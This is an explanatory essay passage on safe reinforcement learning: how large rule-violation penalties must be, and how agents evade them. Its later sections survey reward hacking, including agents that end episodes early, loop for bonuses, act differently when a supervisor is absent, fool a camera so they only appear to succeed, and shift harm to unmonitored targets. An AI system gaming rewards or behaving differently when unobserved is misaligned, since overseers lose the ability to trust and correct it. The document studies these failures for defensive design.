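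The proof also assumes that an agent outside the kernel always fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever it does. There is then a finite value p\* such that, for any penalty above p\*, every optimal policy that starts inside the kernel stays there and has the highest task return of all policies that do. The penalised problem therefore has the same solutions as a constrained problem with d = 0. As with the robot on a dry path, an agent that never fails is never penalised, so raising the penalty further doesn't affect how its safe options compare.

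For tasks that proceed in steps, the formula is

p\* = [ R_doomed · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_low ] / γ^T.

R_doomed is the highest reward for a step taken outside the kernel, and the fraction next to it sums the discount factors for the steps that remain before the failure. R_out is the highest reward for a step that leads outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that leads to a state inside it. V_low is the best safe policy's lowest return from any state in the kernel. The bracket is an upper bound on what an agent could gain by giving up safety. Dividing by γ^T offsets discounting, since the agent may not receive the penalty until T steps later.

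That division can make the required penalty very large. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf that receives −1 per unit of time while it drives, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it is falling off. This badly designed reward encourages the robot to drive over the edge. Driving the whole length takes 5 units of time, and a reward loses 63 per cent of its value for each unit of delay. By their formula, the penalty for hitting the floor must be above 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time, above 295 if it takes 5, and above about 44,000 if it takes 10. If the penalty were applied at the edge of the shelf instead of on the floor, a penalty of 1 would be enough. They advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

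The required penalty also depends on how well the designer wrote the task reward. In a second example, a satellite has to hold a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the reward is 1 at the exact target and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that is going to crash collects no reward first. A reward of 1 for being anywhere near the right distance, at any speed, raises the required penalty to 111, because the satellite can collect reward as it passes the target on its way to failure. A reward function that instead subtracts reward for high speed and thruster use requires a penalty of 136, because it makes some safe manoeuvres look worse than giving up.

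These results apply to rules that allow no violations. If the lawn's owner allows crossings on 5 per cent of deliveries and the path is dry, the best policy uses the whole allowance and averages 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.3. No penalty reliably leads to it. With a penalty below 6 the robot always crosses, and with a penalty above 6 it never does. At exactly 6, both routes score 9, so the robot has no reason to cross on 5 per cent of its trips rather than on all of them. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a task in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10 per cent of the time. Only a penalty of 10 makes that policy optimal, but it also makes taking the risky action any other percentage of the time optimal.

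Their formula requires the viability kernel and the value of the best safe policy, which are usually unknown. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a cruder bound that needs only the discount factor, the lowest and highest task rewards for a single step (r_min and r_max), and a horizon H. H is the longest time that can pass between the moment a violation becomes inevitable and the violation itself. For a car, H is roughly the time it takes to brake to a stop. As before, the outcome of every action must be deterministic.

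In their version, an agent that breaks the rule stays in the unsafe state for ever and receives −C at every step. They show that an optimal agent never takes an unsafe action if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The proof compares the luckiest unsafe agent with the unluckiest safe one. An agent that takes an unsafe action can at best earn r_max for H steps before it starts to pay C, so its return is at most

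[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min at every step, so its discounted return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the upper limit on the unsafe agent's return is below this value. Multiplying both sides of that inequality by 1 − γ and solving for C gives the bound on C.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must be above 0.106. Once the penalty begins, it is subtracted at every step, so its total value is C/(1 − γ), or 10.6. Discounted over the ten steps before it begins, that total is 9.56, the same as the value of ten steps at the highest reward. If H is 100, C must be above 1.73, for a total of 173, which is more than the 100 an agent would collect by earning 1 at every step forever. If a designer ended the episode at the violation and subtracted 0.106 once, the penalty would be a hundred times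 too small.

Because the bound compares two extremes, the penalty it gives is usually larger than a particular task needs. Thomas and colleagues accept this because a program can compute the bound. Their algorithm learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, uses it to predict the next 10 steps, and recalculates C after every episode from the rewards seen so far. The agent can then learn from many violations that happen only in the model. In four simulated tasks, in which robots had to run without falling over or hitting their heads on the ground, the algorithm had fewer violations than several other safe-learning methods and comparable returns.

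The guarantee does not quite cover the program used in the experiments. For a learned model, the safety proof requires the agent to consider every outcome the model allows and assume the worst. In the experiments, the agent averaged over the outcomes instead, because assuming the worst made it too cautious to explore.

### When chance can cause a violation

The assumption behind both results fails on the slippery path. A robot that has set off can't be sure of avoiding the lawn, so even a careful robot sometimes incurs the penalty, and a larger penalty lowers the value of being careful. Massiani and colleagues similarly write that penalties will probably harm task performance when no policy can rule out failure.

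In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) set out to find the right penalty for tasks that involve chance. In their setting, rewards are not discounted, every episode ends in a safe or an unsafe state, and the agent receives the penalty as its reward for ending in an unsafe one. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe one.

Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end eventually. The controllability C (not the cost C of Thomas and colleagues) measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For any two policies, take the state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and note the difference. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. With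 R_min and R_max as the lowest and highest task rewards, the Minmax penalty is the smaller of R_min and

(R_min − R_max) · D/C.

In 2023 they claimed to prove that the optimal policy is safe for any reward below this value and unsafe for any reward above it.

The paper illustrates the formula with a chain of four states. The agent starts in s₀, the goal is s₃, and s₁ is unsafe. From s₀, action a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 1 − p and to s₁ with probability p, and action a₂ reverses these probabilities. From s₂, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Each step has a reward of −1, except a step into s₁, which has a reward of −P. When p = 0, the safe route takes two steps and returns −2, so the agent prefers it when P is above 2. The formula gives the same threshold, since D is 2, C is 1 and the rewards range from −1 to 0.

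When p is above zero, the formula no longer gives the correct threshold for P in this chain. After leaving s₀, the agent either has lost P or is in s₂. The step to s₂ costs 1, and reaching the goal from there takes 1/(1 − p) further steps on average. For p below 0.5, a₁ is more likely than the other action to lead to s₂, so the agent prefers a₁ exactly when P is above 1 + 1/(1 − p). With D = 2 and C = 1 − 2p, the formula instead gives a threshold of 2/(1 − 2p).

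| p | Penalty by the formula | Penalty that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 2.96 |

The claim of exactness is therefore false, even in the paper's own example. With p = 0.25 and P = 3, the optimal policy is safe, although it should be unsafe according to the theorem. The formula goes wrong because it divides by C. As p approaches 0.5, the two actions become almost equally dangerous, so choosing the safer one makes little difference to either the risk or the number of steps, and the two effects cancel. One of the paper's experiments had already suggested this. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues left D out of the formula, the penalty was milder, but the policies were still safe for p close to 0.5.

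The other half of the theorem does hold in this chain, where a penalty harsher than the formula's value makes the agent choose the safer action for every p at which the choice matters. But the definition of C, read literally, gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, which happens in almost any task with more than one safe route, and the formula then divides by zero. The researchers avoid dividing by zero in the chain by counting only two policies as relevant.

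In a conference poster, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) give lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty. They state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. The newest version of the work, retitled *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), presents a way to learn a workable penalty during training. Its abstract no longer claims that this penalty is the smallest.

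The method has changed little since 2023. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has ever estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty. The method requires no knowledge of D or C and has no setting to tune. The 2023 paper tested it in a small grid with one lava cell, where a random action replaced the agent's choice with a certain probability. As this probability rose, the penalty settled at larger values and the agent took safer, longer routes.

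Even a correct Minmax penalty would not give the lawn's owner what she wants. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a safe policy in a way that works like a strict ranking with no tolerance, under which the robot refuses every job. If touching the grass ended the job, a penalty that met their definition would be above the robot's window, and the robot would stay at home. Their approach suits tasks in which the agent has to act and every option carries some risk.

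### How narrow the window is in practice

At q = 0.1, a wide range of penalties worked for the robot, but that was for one house and one rule. A robot with many customers has the same penalty at every house. Suppose that at a second house the parcel is worth 40, the lawn route takes 5 steps and the path takes 35, so that crossing returns 35 and the path returns 5. With q = 0.1, the path is best there only if P is between 33.3 and 50, compared with 6.67 to 90 at the first house, so P must now fall within the narrower range. If q rises to 0.2, no value of P works at the second house, although any value between 7.5 and 45 still works at the first.

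Adding a second rule also narrows the range of penalties that work, because each penalty changes the returns that determine how large the other can be. At the first house, let q be 0.1 again, and add a rule against splashing pedestrians, with penalty P₂. The robot splashes someone on 20 per cent of its trips along the path and never on the lawn, so the path now scores 9 − 0.1P − 0.2P₂. With P₂ = 30, P must be between 13.3 and 30, and once P₂ exceeds 37.5, no value of P makes the robot take the path. If a designer had chosen P = 50 for the lawn rule and then added the splashing rule with P₂ = 30, the robot would stop working, though each penalty was reasonable alone.

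Roy and colleagues measured how quickly good combinations of penalty weights disappear as the number of rules grows. In their arena with the lava and the marker, they tried seven fixed weights for each rule and trained one agent for every combination, which took 7 agents for one rule, 49 for two and 343 for three. Two of the 49 agents trained with two rules followed the rules and did well at the task, but none of the 343 trained with three rules did.

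An agent may fail this test because its weights were wrong or because it learned badly with good weights, and the count doesn't distinguish the two. A finer grid might also have included a combination that worked. But each additional rule multiplies the number of agents needed for the search by seven, so a fourth rule would have required 2,401.

In self-driving research, the penalties that designers publish are often far too small. Knox and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, audited reward functions from published papers by computing the collision rate that each one would accept. The idea is the same as the upper end of the robot's window. On the slippery path, the robot prefers delivering to refusing as long as q is below 9/P, so a penalty of 90 accepts a slide on up to one trip in ten. For a car, the corresponding choice is between driving and staying parked.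 If G stands for the total reward of a trip, the highest acceptable probability of a crash is

(G_success − G_parked) / (G_success − G_crash).

For example, suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, nothing while parked, and −100 for a collision. A trip that ends in a crash halfway totals 5 − 100 = −95, so the acceptable probability of a crash is 10/105, or 9.5 per cent per trip. Under this reward function, a car that crashes about once every 100 kilometres scores no worse than one that stays parked. This leniency is hard to see until the penalty is converted into a crash rate, because 100 points is large next to 1 point per kilometre. The published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could assess in this way implied acceptable collision rates far above those of human drivers.

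The penalty in this example would need to be about 1,000,000 for the reward to allow only one collision in a million kilometres. A reward with a penalty that large is hard to learn from.

### Why large penalties make learning harder

The results above all describe the best policy, which the agent still has to find by trial and error. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 in their lava grid, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and each step subtracted 0.1. Agents with small penalties learned to end their episodes in the lava, while those with large penalties learned to avoid it but took longer to settle on a policy.

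Part of the delay is statistical. If the path's bend is only slightly slippery, with q = 0.01, the window runs from 6.06 to 900. With P = 50, a trip along the path usually scores 9 but scores −41 once in a hundred trips, for an average of 8.5. With P = 500, the rare trip scores −491 and the average is 4. The path is the best choice in both cases, but with the larger penalty the scores vary ten times as much around their average, so the robot needs a hundred times as many trips to estimate that average equally well.

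A single accident can also mislead the agent for a long time. Many learning algorithms move their estimate of an action's value a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If that fraction is a tenth and the estimate for the path is 9, a slide with P = 50 lowers the estimate to 4, and the robot keeps taking the path. With P = 500, the estimate drops to −41, so the robot prefers to refuse. The estimate would need 17 trips without a slide to rise above zero again, but the robot now takes the path only when it tries an action at random. If it does this on 10 per cent of its jobs and chooses each of the three options equally often, it takes the path about once in 30 jobs, and the recovery takes about 500 jobs.

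Neural networks make this worse because they don't store a separate value for each state. An update that lowers the estimate for the slippery bend also lowers the estimates for places that resemble it, including dry stretches of the path. Networks usually learn by reducing the square of their errors, so an error of 500 counts 10,000 times as much as an error of 5. The difference between the lawn and the path is only 6, so training mostly improves the predictions of slides, and the network may never learn which of two safe routes is shorter. Dividing all rewards by 500 keeps the numbers small but shrinks the difference between the routes by the same factor.

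For these reasons, Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though their theorem permits any larger one. They also warn that the theorem may not hold for neural networks. Its proof requires that the penalty not affect values inside the viability kernel, a condition that fails when a network's estimates for some states influence its estimates for others. It is an open question whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

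Large penalties also discourage exploration. A robot that has just started to learn steers badly and may slide onto the grass on half of its trips. Its window is 12 to 18, compared with 6.67 to 90 after training, when q = 0.1. A penalty of 40 is therefore right for the trained robot but too high at the start of training, when the robot will learn to refuse. It then gets almost no practice, so its steering doesn't improve and it keeps refusing.

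Agents that do learn to follow the rule have a different problem, which *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls the safety paradox. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of violations. The agent needs those examples to estimate which states still allow it to avoid breaking the rule, so its estimates get worse and the policy eventually becomes less safe. A larger penalty does not help, because the agent already has a reason to avoid violations but lacks information about which states lead to them.

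### Raising the penalty gradually

One response to these problems is to start with a small penalty and increase it during training. Massiani and colleagues point out that classical optimisation has long had the same difficulty with large penalties. Augmented Lagrangian methods deal with it by adjusting the penalty step by step, keeping it only as large as needed to bring the solution close to the constraint.

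The robot example shows why raising the penalty gradually can help. Suppose the designer wants to end at P = 40, which suits both houses once q has fallen to 0.1. At the start, when q is 0.5, the designer sets P = 15. At the first house the path then scores 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, which beats crossing or refusing, so the robot takes the path and gets practice. As its steering improves, the window's upper limit rises to 30 at q = 0.3 and to 45 at q = 0.2, so the designer can raise the penalty too. If the penalty reaches 40 while q is still 0.3, the robot starts to refuse, as it would have done with a fixed penalty of 40.

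At the second house, the early penalty of 15 is too low. Crossing the lawn there scores 35 − 15 = 20, so the robot keeps crossing until P passes 33.3. In a simulator this only wastes time, but a robot that trains on real lawns will have damaged them by then. It will also have learned to value the shortcut highly and will need more trips to correct its estimate, because changing the penalty changes the value of every option that risks incurring it. For example, when P rises from 15 to 40, the value of crossing at the second house falls from 20 to −5.

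A schedule also requires the designer to choose a starting value, a final value and a speed, rather than one fixed penalty. The method of Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoids these choices because its penalty starts at zero and grows with the range of values the agent has estimated. However, the penalty can never shrink. The estimates include past penalties, so each accident can lower the lowest estimate and raise the next penalty. The researchers consider this an advantage in tasks with a lot of chance, where they want more caution. If a robot is free to refuse the task, though, the penalty could grow beyond the range that works. Other algorithms raise or lower the penalty according to how often the agent breaks the rule.

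Raising the penalty gradually helps an agent reach a window only if one exists. If the bend stays so slippery that q never falls below 0.7, the robot at the first house will cross the lawn while P is below 15 and refuse every job once P is above 15, however slowly the designer raises P.

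## How agents avoid the penalty while breaking the rule

A penalty depends on the violation signal, which may not match the rule. Where they differ, an agent can lower its penalties while breaking the rule as often as before, and raising the penalty does not help. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that fits the reward function but defeats its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in learning systems, many of them involving reward hacking. These accounts show how the failures happen but not how common they are, since few people write up training runs in which nothing odd occurred.

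### Ending the episode to stop the penalties

Suppose the designer penalizes the robot for every step on the grass, not just for entering, and the robot has slid into the middle of a large lawn. The door is 10 steps away, no edge of the lawn is nearer, and delivering this parcel gives a reward of 15. Each step subtracts 1 for time and 1 for being on the grass, so driving to the door returns 15 − 20 = −5. Tipping over ends the episode with a return of 0, so the robot does best to tip over at once. It then lies on the grass until somebody fetches it, but receives no further penalty because the episode has ended. Driving on would be worthwhile only if the grass penalty were below 0.5 per step.

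An agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so it gains by stopping if it expects to lose reward from then on, and by continuing if it expects to earn reward. Adding a constant to all the rewards can therefore change which policy is best when the agent can affect the episode's length. If every episode has the same length, the constant makes no difference because every policy gains the same amount. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves the extreme case for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence, and if none are, it avoids such actions.

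Some learning algorithms are biased towards short or long episodes, which can look like skill on a task where the bias helps. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with two tasks. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so an algorithm that always ends the episode early does badly on the first and well on the second.

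One remedy is to reward the agent for staying in the episode. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains simulated robots to move like people, adds a constant "survival" reward at each step to discourage early endings. For the robot on the lawn, a bonus of more than 0.5 per step makes driving to the door better than tipping over. But the bonus must stay below 1, or the robot loses nothing by lingering on the pavement and has no reason to deliver promptly. If the grass penalty were 2 per step instead of 1, the bonus would have to be above 1.5, so no value would meet both conditions. Penalizing the early ending directly is simpler here. A penalty of 6 for tipping over would make driving on the better choice.

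The designer can also change which events end an episode. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a simulated car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is, but its episode continues. The car therefore can't end its episode early by breaking a rule, although stopped cars become obstacles for the others.

Many designs instead end the episode when the agent breaks the rule. The agent then loses everything it could still have earned, which acts as a penalty the designer never chose. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment that refined an existing policy while an expert could halt the agent with an emergency stop. Stops carried no explicit penalty but ended the episode. The agent still learned to avoid them, but it also drifted away from the policy it was supposed to stay close to, and its success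 rate collapsed.

One remedy is to treat the expert's stop as a truncation, which means that the run ends but the learning program still counts the estimated value of the next state, as though the run had continued. Suppose a robot could still have earned a reward of 9 when the expert stopped it. It would lose that 9 if the stop were treated as an ordinary ending, but not if it were treated as a truncation. With truncation, the only penalty for being stopped is the one the designer chooses.

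When breaking a rule ends the episode, the agent loses its future reward, and the size of this hidden penalty depends on when the agent breaks the rule. *CaRL* (2025) trains simulated cars with a reward for the share of the route completed at each step, multiplied by factors that reduce it for lesser faults. This reward is never negative, so a car can't avoid losses by ending the episode early. Six kinds of infraction end the episode, but only collisions and red lights carry an extra penalty. A car that leaves the road loses only the reward for the rest of the route, so the deterrent weakens as it nears its destination. The loss is up to 90 per cent of the total reward if the car has driven a tenth of the way, but only 2 per cent if it has nearly arrived.

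*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to handle simulated cars that crash. If crashed cars drive on and pay a penalty, agents may learn to stand still, because cars driving randomly early in training collide far more often than they reach a goal. If the simulator removes crashed cars without a penalty, only careful cars reach their goals, and the agents' estimates don't become too pessimistic. However, most cars then vanish within 10 steps at the start of training, so agents rarely practise what comes later. The researchers let crashed cars continue and subtracted 0.75 for each collision, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

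Constrained methods have the same difficulty. If a constraint limits the total number of grass steps in a delivery, tipping over may satisfy it when driving to the door would not. A limit on the share of steps is harder to evade, since a robot that tips over after a single step, taken on the grass, has broken the rule on 100% of its steps. Roy and colleagues use limits of this kind. They also recommend pairing each 0/1 signal c, which penalises a behaviour, with 1 − c, which penalises its absence, so that the designer can require the behaviour instead of forbidding it. Changing the sign of the penalty instead would turn it into a bonus and might make the agent prolong its episodes. Using 1 − c avoids this accidental bonus. Roy and colleagues write that it also leaves the agent's tendency to end episodes unaffected, but with either signal, an agent penalised on most steps can still reduce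 its total penalty by ending the episode early.

A constraint can weaken other penalties in the same reward. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, their method ends the episode with some probability and scales down the reward for that step, including any penalties in it.

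For example, a gentle movement might incur an energy penalty of 1, while a violent one incurs 4 but also breaks a limit and has an 80 per cent chance of ending the episode. The method multiplies the violent movement's penalty by the 20 per cent chance that the episode continues, which reduces it to 0.8, so the violent movement scores better on this term than the gentle one. If the episode is certain to end, the penalty disappears. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewriting every such penalty as a reward that is never negative. If the gentle movement earns 4 and the violent one earns 1, scaling leaves them at 4 and 0.2, still in the right order. The trained robot spent as little as a tenth of the time beyond its soft limits that an unconstrained one did and never broke a hard limit, though only in simulation.

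An agent may also end its episodes early because it has failed to learn the task. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, puts a pit four steps from the start of a small grid and a goal eight steps away. With a reward of 5 for falling into the pit, all 10 trained agents ended up there. The pit is the better choice only if its reward is above 7.77, so this was a failure to learn rather than reward hacking. The agents kept falling in before they had learned the value of reaching the goal. In a task this small, a designer can compute the best policy exactly and compare it with the learned one. If the best policy also ends the episode early, the problem is in the reward; otherwise, the agent needs to explore more.

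### Collecting bonuses in a loop

Bonuses create the opposite problem. The robot put off its delivery because it earned 2 for every step on which it kept the mud rule. An agent can also repeat a loop that earns a bonus each time. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. They rewarded it for riding towards a distant goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it gained reward on one half of each circle and lost none on the other.

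A bonus for following a rule can also create a loop. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 3 each time it cleans muddy wheels on the mat, and there is a puddle next to the mat. Driving into the puddle and back takes two steps and earns 3, for a net gain of 1. With a limit of 100 steps, the robot can do this 44 times and still deliver by the path, for a return of 53 instead of 9. It never carries mud into a house, so the penalty for that has no effect, however large it is. A larger bonus increases the gain from each loop.

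The designer can remove the profitable loop by subtracting 3 whenever clean wheels become muddy. The robot then loses 2 on a trip to the puddle and back. This is potential-based shaping with a potential of −3 for muddy wheels, so it cannot create a profitable loop. The penalty for entering a house with muddy wheels must still be what makes the robot clean them first. Giving the bonus only once per delivery also works, if the robot's state records whether it has already received the bonus.

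In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, yet it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues point out that the circling depended on the course layout as well as the scoring, so checking the reward function alone would not have revealed it.

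In a StarCraft II combat task, Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. One type of enemy has shields that grow back. Instead of destroying these enemies, the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. The agents would have gained nothing from this loop if the reward had also subtracted any health or shields the enemy recovered.

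The standard constrained problem has only costs, which are never negative, so the agent cannot earn reward by complying. But a limit on the share of steps that break the rule can make another loop worthwhile. Suppose a robot can reach a house only by crossing the lawn, and may be on the grass for at most 10 per cent of its steps. Crossing takes 5 steps, 4 of which end on grass. If the robot also drives around on the pavement for 35 steps, the share falls to 4 in 40, which meets the limit. This isn't worthwhile at the usual reward of −1 per step, but at −0.1 the trip returns 16, compared with 0 for refusing. The robot does as much damage to the lawn as it would by crossing directly. Counting grass steps per delivery would stop this, but tipping over would again help the robot to meet the limit.

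### Staying out of the detector's sight

A detector that misses violations at random does little harm if the designer knows how often it misses them. If it records half of all crossings, the robot loses P/2 per crossing on average, so the penalty must be above 12 instead of 6 to make the path worthwhile. A constraint with d = 0 needs no correction, because any crossing still raises the expected number of recorded crossings above zero. With d = 0.05, however, the robot could cross on 10 per cent of its deliveries while the detector recorded crossings on only 5 per cent.

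The problem is much worse if the agent can influence what the detector misses. Suppose a hedge hides one side of the lawn from the camera, and crossing there takes one extra step. The hidden route returns 14 and never incurs a penalty, so it beats the path, which returns 9, however large P is. It is also feasible in the constrained problem with d = 0, because its recorded cost is zero.

A small chance of detection behind the hedge may not be enough to deter the robot. If the camera records 1 per cent of crossings there, a penalty P above 500 is enough to keep the robot on the path when it is dry. But if the path is slippery and the robot slides off it in full view of the camera on 10 per cent of trips, taking the path incurs ten times as many penalties on average as crossing behind the hedge. Raising P then makes the path even less attractive than the hidden crossing, so no value of P will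 stop the robot from crossing there.

Leike and colleagues' 2017 collection of small grid worlds includes a test of this problem called the absent-supervisor environment. The agent can reach its goal by a long route or by a forbidden shortcut. In half the episodes, a supervisor is present and penalises the shortcut, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. The designers wanted the agent to take the long route every time, but the standard learning agents they trained took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. This policy maximises the recorded reward, so more training would not correct it.

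To avoid the penalty reliably, the agent must be able to tell when the supervisor is absent. If it couldn't, it would be penalized half the times it broke the rule, and a large enough penalty would deter it. The lawn's owner could similarly move the camera at random between two positions, one for each side of the hedge, without letting the robot observe which is in use. A penalty above 12 would then deter both crossings. Random inspection works only if every part of the lawn is sometimes in view, because the robot could still cross without penalty anywhere the camera never covers.

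Human observers can also have blind spots. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips, all from a single angle, and asking which clip was closer to success. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Christiano's team solved this problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

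Klissarov and colleagues describe another case, in which the detector had a full view but checked the wrong thing. They trained an agent for the dungeon game NetHack to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It succeeded an unprecedented 40 per cent of the time, but it did most of the work on the first level, where it looked for a yellow mold and ate it. This made the player character hallucinate, so the monsters on screen kept changing their appearance until one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The reward program used as the detector checked only the picture, so it counted this as success. Checking the monster's identity in the game's internal data would have prevented this.

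Earlier agents trained in the same environment without finding the loophole. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because it explored more thoroughly, helped by a reward model based on a language model's judgements of progress. A detector that works for one agent may therefore fail for a more capable one.

### Moving the harm to something no rule mentions

Suppose a vegetable bed lies beside the lawn, and driving through it takes 7 steps, for a return of 13. Without a penalty, the robot crosses the lawn. With any lawn penalty above 2, it drives through the bed instead, damaging vegetables that the owner may value more than the grass. No lawn penalty, however large, makes it take the path. The constrained problem with d = 0 also sends it through the bed, because the lawn's cost function is zero there.

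The designer could add a penalty for the bed, but then the robot might choose the neighbour's drive. Baker and colleagues had this problem when they trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground, another case in *AI Finds A Way*. An early version had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. The agents later learned two tricks that the penalty did not cover. Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them over the hiders' defences, and hiders pushed ramps out through the boundary walls.

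A constraint can omit something important in the same way. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur describes an internship project at the game company Ubisoft that used the method of Roy and colleagues. The vehicles had to reach the end of a path while staying close to it and keeping to a target speed. A few hours into training, they were turning around at the start and driving away at the right speed until the episode ended. This met all the constraints because the path constraint measured only how far a vehicle was to the left or right of the path, not its direction of travel.

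Brodeur added a constraint that required progress along the path, and after about 20 hours of training the vehicles drove as intended. The fault was easy to fix because it was obvious on video and simple to describe. Automatically adjusting the weights could not have revealed it, because the weights were correct for the constraints as written.

A broader cost signal reduces the need to foresee each harm. The designer can list the places where the robot may drive, rather than those it must avoid, and set c to 1 everywhere else. This covers the vegetable bed and the neighbour's drive even if nobody thought of them. However, the signal also records harmless departures, such as a slide onto gravel. If this raises the share of path trips with a violation from 10 to 30 per cent, the range of penalties that work narrows from 6.67–90 to 8.57–30. The list also restricts only where the robot goes,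 so it would not prevent noise or a collision on the path.

### Rules that hold only in familiar situations

An agent can follow a rule perfectly throughout training without having learned it. Suppose the robot trains at houses where the lawn is always to the left of the path, and it learns to keep right whenever it sees grass. It incurs no penalties, so increasing the penalty changes nothing, and it also satisfies a constraint with d = 0. If 5 per cent of its customers have the lawn on the right, the robot will drive onto those lawns, and if training has ended, it will receive no penalty for doing so.

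Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this kind of failure with a simulator of diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and its main measure of success is the share of time the patient's blood sugar stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They compared eight constrained algorithms, including those of Achiam and colleagues and of Tessler and colleagues. For each combination of three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups, every algorithm trained on one simulated patient and then treated nine others. The patients differed in how strongly they responded to insulin, which the agent could not observe directly.

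The researchers counted a policy as safe if it kept blood sugar in range more than 80 per cent of the time and scored below 5 on a standard risk index. Seven of the eight algorithms met both conditions on average with the training patients, but none did with the new patients. The seven had kept blood sugar in range 83 to 89 per cent of the time in training, and this fell by 8 to 13 percentage points with the new patients. The eighth kept it in range only 37 per cent of the time even in training.

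Training on a single patient is an extreme case. The test also ran for seven days, while training ran for one, so some of the decline may come from errors that build up over a longer period. The study did not include fixed penalties, but these would use the same cost signal from the same patient, and a fixed coefficient adds no information about other patients.

Changing the number of agents can also take a policy outside its training conditions. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trains groups of three simulated robots and then adds more robots and obstacles to a map of the same size. In the developers' own comparison, the competing methods stopped keeping the robots safe as the map became crowded, while their method, which directly controls the robots' movements to keep them within the constraints, continued to do so.

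More varied training can make the gap very small. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their cars with fixed penalties on about 10,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 10,000 new ones. The collision rate rose only from 0.38 to 0.44 per cent, and the rate of leaving the road from 0.26 to 0.31 per cent. But the new scenes came from the same collection as the old ones, and the cars were only partly robust to unusual scenes.

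A designer can detect the failure only by testing the agent in situations that it did not meet in training. If 5 per cent of houses have the lawn on the right, a test at 60 randomly chosen new houses has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Finding a fault that affects 1 house in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 houses. Both figures assume that the test houses are a representative sample of the customers' houses, since testing more houses with the lawn on the left would not reveal the fault.

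Kwon and colleagues also tested a filter that checks the agent's actions during use. It predicts how each likely action would affect the patient's blood sugar, based partly on the patient's recent history, and makes actions with dangerous predicted effects less likely. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the filter raised the time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the algorithms. The gains were smaller and less consistent for patients without pumps, and for some algorithms blood sugar fluctuated more. The filter did little for the algorithm that had failed in training, because it chooses mainly among actions to which the agent already assigns a high probability. A simpler filter with fixed thresholds often made results worse. It corrected high blood sugar so strongly that the level fell too low, then recommended food, which raised it again.

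## What a constraint requires that a penalty does not

Suppose the path has its slippery bend, with q = 0.1, and the lawn's owner sets d = 0.2, allowing the robot onto the grass on up to 20 per cent of deliveries. A robot that always takes the path slides onto the grass on 10 per cent of its trips, which leaves half the allowance unused. The best feasible policy uses the rest by crossing the lawn on purpose on one delivery in nine and taking the path on the others. Its expected cost is 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.2, and its task return is 9 + 6/9 = 9.67.

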